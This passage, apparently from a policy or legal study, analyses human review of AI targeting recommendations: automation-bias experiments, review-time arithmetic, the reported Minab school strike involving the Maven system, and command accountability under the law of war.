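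Planning a convoy is much more dangerous than planning a text, but the question about assumptions applies just as easily. The convoy's commander can ask what has to be true for the plan to work, perhaps that the bridge is standing, the trucks' recorded weights are correct, and no other unit wants the bridge at 18:00. Somebody can check each of these separately.

### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 3 percent of them, or 30, are wrong. A two-hour check catches 80 percent of the errors, and a one-minute look catches 30 percent. These figures are invented, but the calculation works for any others:

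errors that pass = recommendations × error rate × (1 − share caught)

| | One-minute look | Two-hour check |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | About 17 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Errors caught | 9 | 24 |
| Errors that pass | 21 | 6 |

The thorough check catches 15 more errors and takes about 1,983 more hours, or roughly 132 hours for each extra error. The added time is justified if an error means bombing the wrong building, but not if it means sending ten extra blankets.

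If all 1,000 recommendations arrive in one day and people work eight-hour shifts, the quick look needs about two people and the thorough check needs 250. A headquarters with ten checkers has 80 hours, or less than five minutes per recommendation. Its written procedure may require a thorough check of everything, but whoever set the staffing and the tempo has made that impossible. US Central Command's system for attacking more than a thousand targets every 24 hours would need about 83 people checking at any given time, day and night, to spend two hours on each target.

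Ten checkers can catch more errors by choosing which recommendations to check thoroughly. In 80 hours they can give 32 recommendations the thorough check and the other 968 a quick look. They catch nine or ten errors in all if they choose the 32 at random, but about 14 if they choose well enough that the 32 include ten of the errors. They might start with recommendations that depend on old data or could get someone killed.

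An approver can therefore fairly answer only for what they had time to check. After one minute, the officer can vouch that the recommendation is of a permitted kind, that its sources show recent dates and that no warning is on the screen, but not that the road is open. The person who allowed only one minute is mainly responsible for the 15 extra errors. That person could have reduced the number of recommendations, added staff, extended the deadline or accepted the risk in writing. An officer who had two hours but used one minute cannot blame a lack of time.

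### Experiments on automation bias

The share of errors a checker catches also depends on how strongly the AI's advice influences the checker. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. It reviews 22 experiments, 20 of them with novice participants, and finds no agreed way to measure either kind of reliance, though four measures are common.

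| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Switch fraction | How often people change their answer to match the AI's |
| Relative AI reliance | When the person was wrong and the AI right, how often the person adopted the AI's answer |
| Relative self-reliance | When the person was right and the AI wrong, how often the person kept the right answer |
| Weight of advice | How far people move an estimate towards the AI's |

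The switch fraction says little by itself, because switching is good when the AI is right. Ideally both relative measures would be 100 percent. In the dermatology study they were 64.3 and 64.6 percent. The weight of advice applies to numbers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an officer first thinks a camp needs 40 sacks, the planner recommends 60, and the officer settles on 50, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the officer ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

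In the best-known experiment in a security setting, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The results resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know only a little about a subject are overconfident.

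In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the first experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. On the easier ones, where participants could verify the answer themselves, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these trials and the comparison group in 9 percent, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

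The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when told it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. In both groups, people failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, though this could reflect distrust of the AI, confidence in their first answer, or both. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but they cannot prove it, and the two groups took the test three years apart.

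A medical trial gives less reason to rely on training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3 percent and the other group scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Because the trial had no group without AI, some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice.

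Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

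In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. To study time pressure, they set a time limit for half the images. The AI improved performance overall, but in 7 percent of the assessments an expert changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. The time limit made these errors larger but not more frequent. The AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and more when time was short.

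Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which wrong AI answers misled doctors in 12 observations, or 0.2 percent. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people who reviewed legal cases with AI caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some.

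The studies divide by different totals, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The 0.2 and 7 percent are shares of all assessments. The dermatology result covers only the 23 cases where the AI was wrong but seemed to have a source, and physicians gave up their right answer in 15 of them. When an AI is rarely wrong, people rarely follow it into error, even if they would accept nearly all of its mistakes. A headquarters that wants to know how good its checkers are should therefore look at the cases where the AI was wrong.

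### What improves checking

One remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance, although participants preferred and trusted the designs that did not require it. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three interventions of this general type, which force people to stop and think, failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The dermatologists and pathologists also answered first, and some still abandoned correct answers. Even so, recording the first answer lets an investigator see whether the officer changed it and why.

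*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides better evidence of how much showing uncertainty helps. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating from three other AI models and a traffic-light color for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial does not separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The relief headquarters could mark in red every line of the draft that depends on an estimated headcount or a road report close to the 48-hour limit.

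Explanations work only if they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A dated photograph of the bridge would make checking easier, but ten paragraphs of reasoning might not.

Refusing should also take no more work than accepting. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review suggested emissions figures from company reports. Some only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them, and those who had to correct them accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. If a duty officer who rejects a route has to plan a new one before 05:45, the headquarters is discouraging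 refusals, so somebody else should do the replanning.

### Limited choices and felt responsibility

A designer can also prevent mistakes by disabling dangerous options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the person left in charge in *Don't blame me*. Each of the 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone running into trouble, such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe. It never greyed out the correct action. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

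People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people who could select from two, four or six, and responsibility did not differ significantly among those three groups. People with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not vary with the number of actions. The abstract reports the same for the AI, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

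Performance followed the same pattern. The group with one action made better and faster choices, while narrowing six actions to four or two did not significantly improve performance. People rarely rejected every action. The counts for the four groups total 50 of 2,800 decisions, although the discussion section gives 44.

Participants were not drone experts, nothing real was at stake, and the study measured how responsible people felt, not whether they should answer for the crash. The result is still a problem for designers, because safety improved only when the AI left people no real choice, which was also when they stopped feeling responsible. Faas and colleagues think designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, options that preserve the feeling of responsibility but give the person no way to prevent the harm. A duty officer who can only click "approve" or "reject" has a pseudo-choice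 if nobody can plan by hand and rejecting the draft means that no trucks leave.

### When the AI is more accurate than the checker

If the AI makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it, the check may add little or even do harm. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but beat both when the people were better. The overall disadvantage disappeared when the reviewers counted only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

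Medical trials have found similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with ordinary resources, but again the doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone.

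A checker who is less accurate than the AI can still be valuable if disagreement between them prompts a further check, because people and AI may make different kinds of mistake. Suppose the AI is wrong 3 percent of the time and the duty officer 10 percent, their mistakes are unrelated, and each question has two possible answers. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 124 times, with the AI wrong in 27 of those cases and the officer in 97. Always accepting the officer's answer would raise the number of errors from 30 to 100. But if each disagreement leads to a two-hour check that catches 80 percent of the AI's errors and seldom rejects a correct answer, the headquarters catches about 22 of the 30 errors in 248 hours, plus the time the officer needs to form a view. The full check caught 24 and took 2,000 hours.

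Two experiments support the reply. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI checked the facts in 1,918 AI outputs, and the cases where it was least confident went to people who had evidence to consult. This combination was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people worked with two AIs on quiz questions, only about a third of which they could answer alone. The teams got 81.7 percent right, compared with the roughly 75 percent they would have got by always choosing the better AI's answer.

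*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers helped when the AI was right but didn't help meaningfully when it was wrong. People who had seen the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

The reply therefore depends on how independent the checker is. If the duty officer and the planner both rely on the same outdated road report, they will make the same mistake and the check will miss it. An officer who phones the seventh camp has evidence the planner lacks. Where nobody can get such evidence, it would be more honest to drop the routine check and hold the official who approved the system accountable for its error rate. A person would still have to make the reserved decisions.

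### Signs of nominal approval

Approval is nominal when a person signs without properly checking. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites Green's 2022 argument that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. A superior can look for three signs of this in the records: near-total acceptance, very short review times and no recorded refusals.

A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of careless checking, because most of a good AI's recommendations should be accepted. In the example with 30 errors in 1,000 recommendations, a thorough checker who rejected only wrong ones would still accept 97.6 percent, and a quick checker would accept 99.1 percent. The quiz teams' final answers differed from both AIs' answers only 7.7 percent of the time, and the teams still did better than the AIs.

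A lack of refusals is more informative when the checker has reviewed more recommendations. If tests suggest that the AI is wrong about 3 percent of the time, a checker who catches 30 percent of errors should refuse about nine recommendations in 1,000. The chance of no refusals in 1,000 would be less than 1 in 8,000, so either nobody is checking or the AI is much better than its tests suggested. After only 100 recommendations, the chance of no refusals is about 40 percent, so their absence is very weak evidence of either.

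Review times need similar care. If an officer approves thirty trucks in forty seconds, either the officer did not open the road reports or the time stamp covers only the final click after an hour's work. Review times are also disputed in the case of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected combatants in Gaza. According to Kahn and colleagues, early reports that operators had only seconds per target were probably wrong, and the way the military used Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted. Dorsey writes that when AI generates very long target lists, time pressure can lead people to skip verification. If Kahn and colleagues are right, an investigator should question the commanders who set the confidence threshold before questioning the operators who applied it.

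A direct test is to plant errors, as the medical trials did. Over a month, the systems officer could put ten false lines into the drafts, such as a closed road or a camp with half its real headcount, and, before the trucks leave, remove any that the duty officers miss. Catching eight would show that their approval is a real safeguard, but if they catch only two, the director knows that it offers little protection and becomes responsible for leaving the arrangement as it is.

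## Tracing a failure: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command, which ran the American attack, was using the Maven Smart System to help choose targets. The school had once been part of a military base, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site.

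Most of what the public knows about this mistake comes from anonymous officials. More than two dozen current and former officials spoke to Bloomberg for a September 2026 investigation, which NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* recounts at length. Some described a Pentagon inquiry that the department has not released, so outsiders cannot check their statements against it. The satellite images and missile fragments are public and are much firmer evidence.

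### The strike and its victims

On 7 March President Trump told reporters, without giving evidence, that Iran had hit the school. The next day, according to Allam's *The US built a blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties*, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Just Security reports that a preliminary US military inquiry then concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that outdated intelligence had caused a targeting error. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it carried out the strike is strong.

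Nobody has produced a final count of the dead. Local authorities reported at least 156, including 120 children, according to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. UN investigators reported 157 (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, a figure Human Rights Watch (2026) repeats. In June, a Bloomberg report reprinted by the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), put the total at nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children. In September, Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

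Iranian state media's figure of 168 killed has been reported in two ways. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives it as the total, most of them children. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* gives 168 children and 14 teachers, which would make 182. Someone may have mistaken the total of 168 for the number of children.

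### From naval base to school

The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to an Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from local families. Just Security dates the school's separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images suggest the dividing walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

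In 2019 a US intelligence analyst studying possible future targets noticed the changes. The Los Angeles Times reports that the analyst noted them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. According to the New York Times, an analyst also told one other person that the building looked like a school. Colleagues reviewed the same building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

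The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering updates by hand. Its partly automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for both. In 2020 the GAO, Congress's audit office, described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs". Commanders therefore had good reason to doubt old entries, even if nobody had told them about this one. Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source on targets and on places that forces must not strike.

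Correcting such a database takes a long time. In 2017, when relations with North Korea worsened, intelligence staff began to update several thousand targets there, using new satellite pictures and other intelligence. Updating the critical information took them more than a year. If "several thousand" means 3,000, they updated fewer than 250 targets a month. At that rate, updating 1,000 targets in Iran would have taken at least four months.

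The New York Times reported that targeting officials used images that were seven years old and did not show the school. But by early 2019, seven years before the strike, the school's walls were up and a commercial satellite had photographed its football pitch. Either the officials' images were older than reported, or someone looked at a school and did not recognise it. Investigators should ask who failed to order new images in the first case, and who interpreted the old ones in the second.

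### How the school became a first-day target

Before the war, US planners looked for targets whose loss would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and gave high priority to sites of the Guard's navy. Central Command officers created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch cites. The site, still under its old classification, also went into Maven with other possible targets. Maven recommended it for the first day, officials told Bloomberg.

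On this account, people had already mislabeled the building before Maven helped move it up the target list, so AI did not discover the target. This fits the wider use of Maven described in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

Maven also had more than one supplier. Palantir built the system, but The Decoder reports that it contained Anthropic's Claude model, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Trump had ordered Anthropic's products phased out the day before. It is unclear whether Claude helped recommend the school. If it did, Anthropic was badly placed to notice, because the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

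The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that AI decided on its own to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. His opinion is informed and probably right, but it does not come from the inquiry.

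### Who was supposed to notice old intelligence

Officials told Bloomberg that some military personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It remains unclear where that expectation came from. The officials thought some people at Central Command had relied on the AI too much, a form of automation bias.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that neither the data in Maven nor the task of finding faults in the intelligence was the company's responsibility, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the information in Maven, but that users of such tools often develop a working understanding that differs from the contract. So Palantir could be right about its contract, and officers could still have believed that Maven was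 checking the intelligence for them.

After the strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it could "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". Hindustan Times describes the additions as new tools to catch inconsistencies that human reviewers might miss. The change shows that the check was technically possible, but not that Palantir owed it to the Pentagon in February. The company employs former senior officers who keep the software running inside secure military sites, so it may have been able to learn what users believed.

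CNN's reporting complicates this account. According to The New Arab, three sources told the network that repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence went unheeded for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. Both accounts could be true if the platform showed that a record was old but did not compare it with newer images. But they have different consequences for the staff. People who received no warning relied on a safeguard that did not exist, while anyone who dismissed one took a risk or followed a superior who had taken it. Records of the alerts and of who closed them could show which happened.

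### A thousand targets in a day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to settle the target list.

Planners had prepared first-day targets in advance, so the pace of the strikes does not show how fast anyone checked them. The advance planning also makes the haste harder to justify, because a government that chooses the date of an attack can postpone it. Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from reacting to targets that appear in combat, especially when a government starts the operation by choice.

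The Pentagon also had fewer people to look for civilians at risk. Under a 2022 plan, it had assigned around 200 people to reducing civilian harm. Allam reports that the administration dissolved this mission and fired inspectors general, who audit government departments from within. According to Bloomberg's sources, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

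The rules did not require such a review, so the old team might not have examined the school either, but the cuts greatly reduced the chance that anyone would. At ten minutes per target, one person needs about 21 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, while ten people need about two days.

The targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for the decision to strike. They and their planners must distinguish military targets from civilian buildings. A commander can also order target vetting, an optional check in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign.

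The Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command vetted targets before the war. If it vetted the school, it missed the analyst's remark and years of visible changes. If it did not, somebody chose which targets to leave out of the vetting. The Pentagon has published no account of who approved this strike, what that person saw or how long they had to decide.

### Whether people or AI failed

O'Connor writes that former officials told Newsweek that AI systems in the Iran war had largely done what their programmers intended, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. They were speaking about the war as a whole, but their view fits what officials have described at Minab, where Maven received a record listing the building as military and treated it as a military site.

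However, software can work as designed and still be the wrong thing to rely on. Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, told Newsweek that the military deploys these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether faster and larger attacks lead to victory, and Feldstein thinks leaders confused such attacks with victory. People chose to measure success by volume, which left less time to examine each building.

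Bloomberg's sources disagree with the former officials less than the headlines suggest. They blame heavy reliance on AI, which is a human failure like the outdated record, the shortened schedule and the smaller staff. The sources also have an interest in where the blame falls, since officers may prefer to blame a program and Palantir has a business reason to blame the data. Without the inquiry's evidence, nobody outside the government can say how much each failure contributed.

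### Duties and their holders

The table matches each reported failure to a duty. This analysis is based on the published accounts and is not a finding of the Pentagon's inquiry.

| Failure | Duty | Holder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database listed a school as a military site | Keep the information correct and current | Defense Intelligence Agency, the data owner | Strong: public images and the preliminary US inquiry |
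| The 2019 remark did not reach the database | Pass a doubt to someone who can correct the record | No agreed holder | Anonymous officials |
| Nobody caught the old classification during targeting | Test the intelligence behind each target | Disputed between Maven's users and its supplier, Palantir | Anonymous officials and Palantir's statement |
| People ignored warnings to verify old intelligence | Act on a warning | The operating staff, and any superior who told them to continue | Three anonymous CNN sources |
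| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Look independently for civilians at risk | None, because the review was optional | Anonymous officials |
| Someone approved a school as a target | Distinguish military from civilian sites | The commander who approved the strike | The strike itself, though the approver's name is not public |
| Staff had too little time and too few reviewers | Set a pace that people can check | The Trump administration, including Hegseth for the staff cuts | Anonymous officials, and Allam on the cuts |

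The Defense Intelligence Agency's failure is the clearest. It had years to correct one entry, and a correct entry would almost certainly have kept the school off the list. An agency spokesperson told Bloomberg that its analysts draw on all intelligence sources to maintain their information, but did not directly address the mislabeled school. The agency's old database only partly excuses the failure, because the agency is also responsible for the delay in replacing it. The error lasted through three presidential terms, so the present administration did not create it.

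The analyst who wrote the remark in 2019 did more than most people in this chain. Somebody had to transfer the remark from one system to the other, but the reports identify nobody with that duty. An organisation can easily miss such a gap, because the analyst could believe the matter was reported while the database's editors believed there was nothing to report.

There was also no agreement on who was responsible for checking for old intelligence during targeting. If Maven were a supporting command, its commander would have to explain its limits, and Central Command would have to learn them. Palantir's contract may have covered the duty to explain those limits on paper, but some of the people using the system did not know whether Maven checked that a target's classification was still true. One sentence in their instructions could have told them that it did not. Central Command was responsible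 for making sure its own staff knew this, and Palantir should have corrected the misunderstanding if it knew about it.

The commander who approved the strike is accountable for that decision, whatever the AI recommended. How much blame the commander deserves depends on the time available and any warnings they saw. An officer with one minute, a target labeled as military and no alert could not have discovered the school alone, but one who knew that the images were seven years old could have asked for a new image or removed the target from the first day's list.

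Those who set the pace are responsible for the checks that could not be done because of it. Central Command's leaders could have told the administration that they could not verify so many targets in time, but it is not public whether they did. Hegseth had authority over both Central Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and could have ordered the agency to update the Iranian targets before the war, as intelligence staff had done for North Korea.

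More time would have helped save the school only if someone had been specifically assigned to use it to look at recent images. Otherwise, staff who trusted Maven to detect outdated intelligence might have spent an extra week on other matters.

### The UN mission's finding

In a report published in September 2026, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack when it struck the school. According to KBC, the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the damage did not come from a stray missile or from the attack on the neighbouring base. This is consistent with the reports of an outdated classification, since the missiles hit the building that Central Command had aimed at.

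The mission also found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence, and that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly.

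The intelligence about a commander may add a link to the chain. Bloomberg's sources trace the target to an old label on a building, but a report about a person would have come from another source, whose owner should have vouched for it. The finding of recklessness also depends on what people knew. CNN's account of ignored warnings supports the finding, while Bloomberg's account of staff who expected Maven to catch such errors supports it less, at least for those staff.

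The mission had no access to Iran. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that further investigation was needed and that the mission had interviewed 73 witnesses for the whole report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters (UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026)). The mission relied partly on media reports about the preliminary US inquiry to conclude that American forces were responsible, so that conclusion is not fully independent of the press. The report is not legally binding, though courts might use it later.

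The US government rejected the findings. Anna Kelly, a White House spokesperson, accused the council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran's government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave them no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the council. As reported by Gulf News, neither statement explains how the school became a target. Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. On 14 July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

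### Congress and the unpublished inquiry

In early March, 46 Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon to demand an explanation for the strike. On 12 March, within two weeks of the strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the Pentagon had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer the House members publicly because its inquiry was still under way. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, a Military Times report republished by the Argentine defence university UNDEF, describes both letters.

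Cooper had ordered that inquiry and, to make it more independent, appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to lead it. The general submitted the results in April. They then went to Central Command for review and were still there in late June, the Los Angeles Times reports. Central Command was therefore reviewing an investigation of its own strike. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency.

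Within a week of the strike, military analysts had completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which cover questions such as whether a strike hit its intended target. These stages already indicated that the United States was responsible. But leaders had not ordered the third stage, a standard intelligence review that would help establish what went wrong, according to CNN's Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

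In September, officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been effectively complete for several months, but a Pentagon spokesperson said the matter was still under investigation. In the latest public report on its status, on 23 October, EconoTimes described the inquiry as unpublished and AI's role as unresolved. After the Republicans' defeats in the November midterm elections, Democrats will control the congressional committees from January 2027 and can then subpoena the report.

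## Judging commanders and states under the law of war

The published accounts of the Minab strike point to failures in several offices. A lawyer deciding who is accountable for such an attack considers four questions in turn, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

| Question | Test | Main treaty articles |
|---|---|---|
| Was the attack unlawful? | The attackers aimed at civilians or civilian buildings, expected excessive civilian harm, or neglected feasible precautions | Additional Protocol I, Articles 48, 51, 52 and 57 |
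| Does the state answer for it? | Members of its armed forces broke the law | Additional Protocol I, Article 91 |
| Did an individual commit a crime? | A person carried out, ordered or assisted a war crime, with the required intent and knowledge | Rome Statute, Articles 8, 25 and 30 |
| Did a superior fail to prevent or punish a crime? | Forces under the superior's control committed a crime, and the superior knew or should have known but did not take reasonable measures | Rome Statute, Article 28 |

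By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. All three are still bound by customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they accept them as binding, which contains many of the same rules. None of the three has joined the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals. The ICC could therefore normally try an American officer over Minab only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction. An American court-martial is more realistic, though the Statute is still the fullest written guide to the crimes.

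### Whether the attack was unlawful

The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, sets out the tests for an attack in order in its online casebook. The law must permit both the weapon and the tactic. The target must be a fighter, a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting, or a military objective. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military advantage, a test called proportionality. Finally, the attackers must take all feasible precautions.

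Tomahawk missiles are lawful weapons, and no treaty bans software that ranks targets, so a lawyer looking at Minab would move quickly to the second test. Under Article 52, a building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt whether a school is serving a military purpose, attackers must presume it is not.

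An attack can be unlawful even when an AI system finds the right target. In late 2023, an experimental AI audio tool gave Israeli forces an estimated location for Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, report that the military approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy consider the harm foreseeably disproportionate. A court would have to establish how many deaths the commanders expected, because the test concerns expected harm rather than the actual death toll. For a conviction at the ICC, the expected harm would also have to be "clearly" excessive.

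Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer whom Scharf and Bazzy cite, says that no fixed number of civilian deaths can be acceptable for a whole category of targets. Fifteen deaths might be proportionate in one attack and not in another. A commander therefore cannot determine whether an attack is proportionate from a number stored in the software's settings. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that relying too heavily on computer models may displace the contextual judgement that a lawful decision requires.

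### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. At Minab, the duty would fall on the officers who prepared the target and the commander who approved it. It probably would not fall on the supplier, or on a database editor who took no part in planning the attack.

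The editor's neglect still matters when lawyers judge the state, because Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) therefore argues that armed forces have to keep verifying their intelligence, not only on the eve of an attack.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and lawyers judge it by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. According to *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, this standard gives commanders considerable room for judgement. Courts consider the information the commander had or should have sought. Using hindsight would condemn commanders for not knowing facts that nobody could have discovered in time, while considering only what they knew would let them avoid blame by not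 asking questions.

Suppose the commander of the supply column wants to shell a warehouse that an AI system has labeled an ammunition store. The commander checks a photograph taken that morning and a separate patrol report, which both support the label. Even if a family moved in an hour ago, the commander has probably done what was feasible to verify the target. But if the photograph is six years old and a drone is available, a reasonable commander would send the drone to check first.

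An AI system's recommendation can be part of the evidence, but it does not verify the records it was based on. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law lets people use automated tools, within limits, for some of the judgements it requires. Those limits are not settled. A commander should at least find out whether the system checks the age of its data, because some users of Maven wrongly assumed that Maven did.

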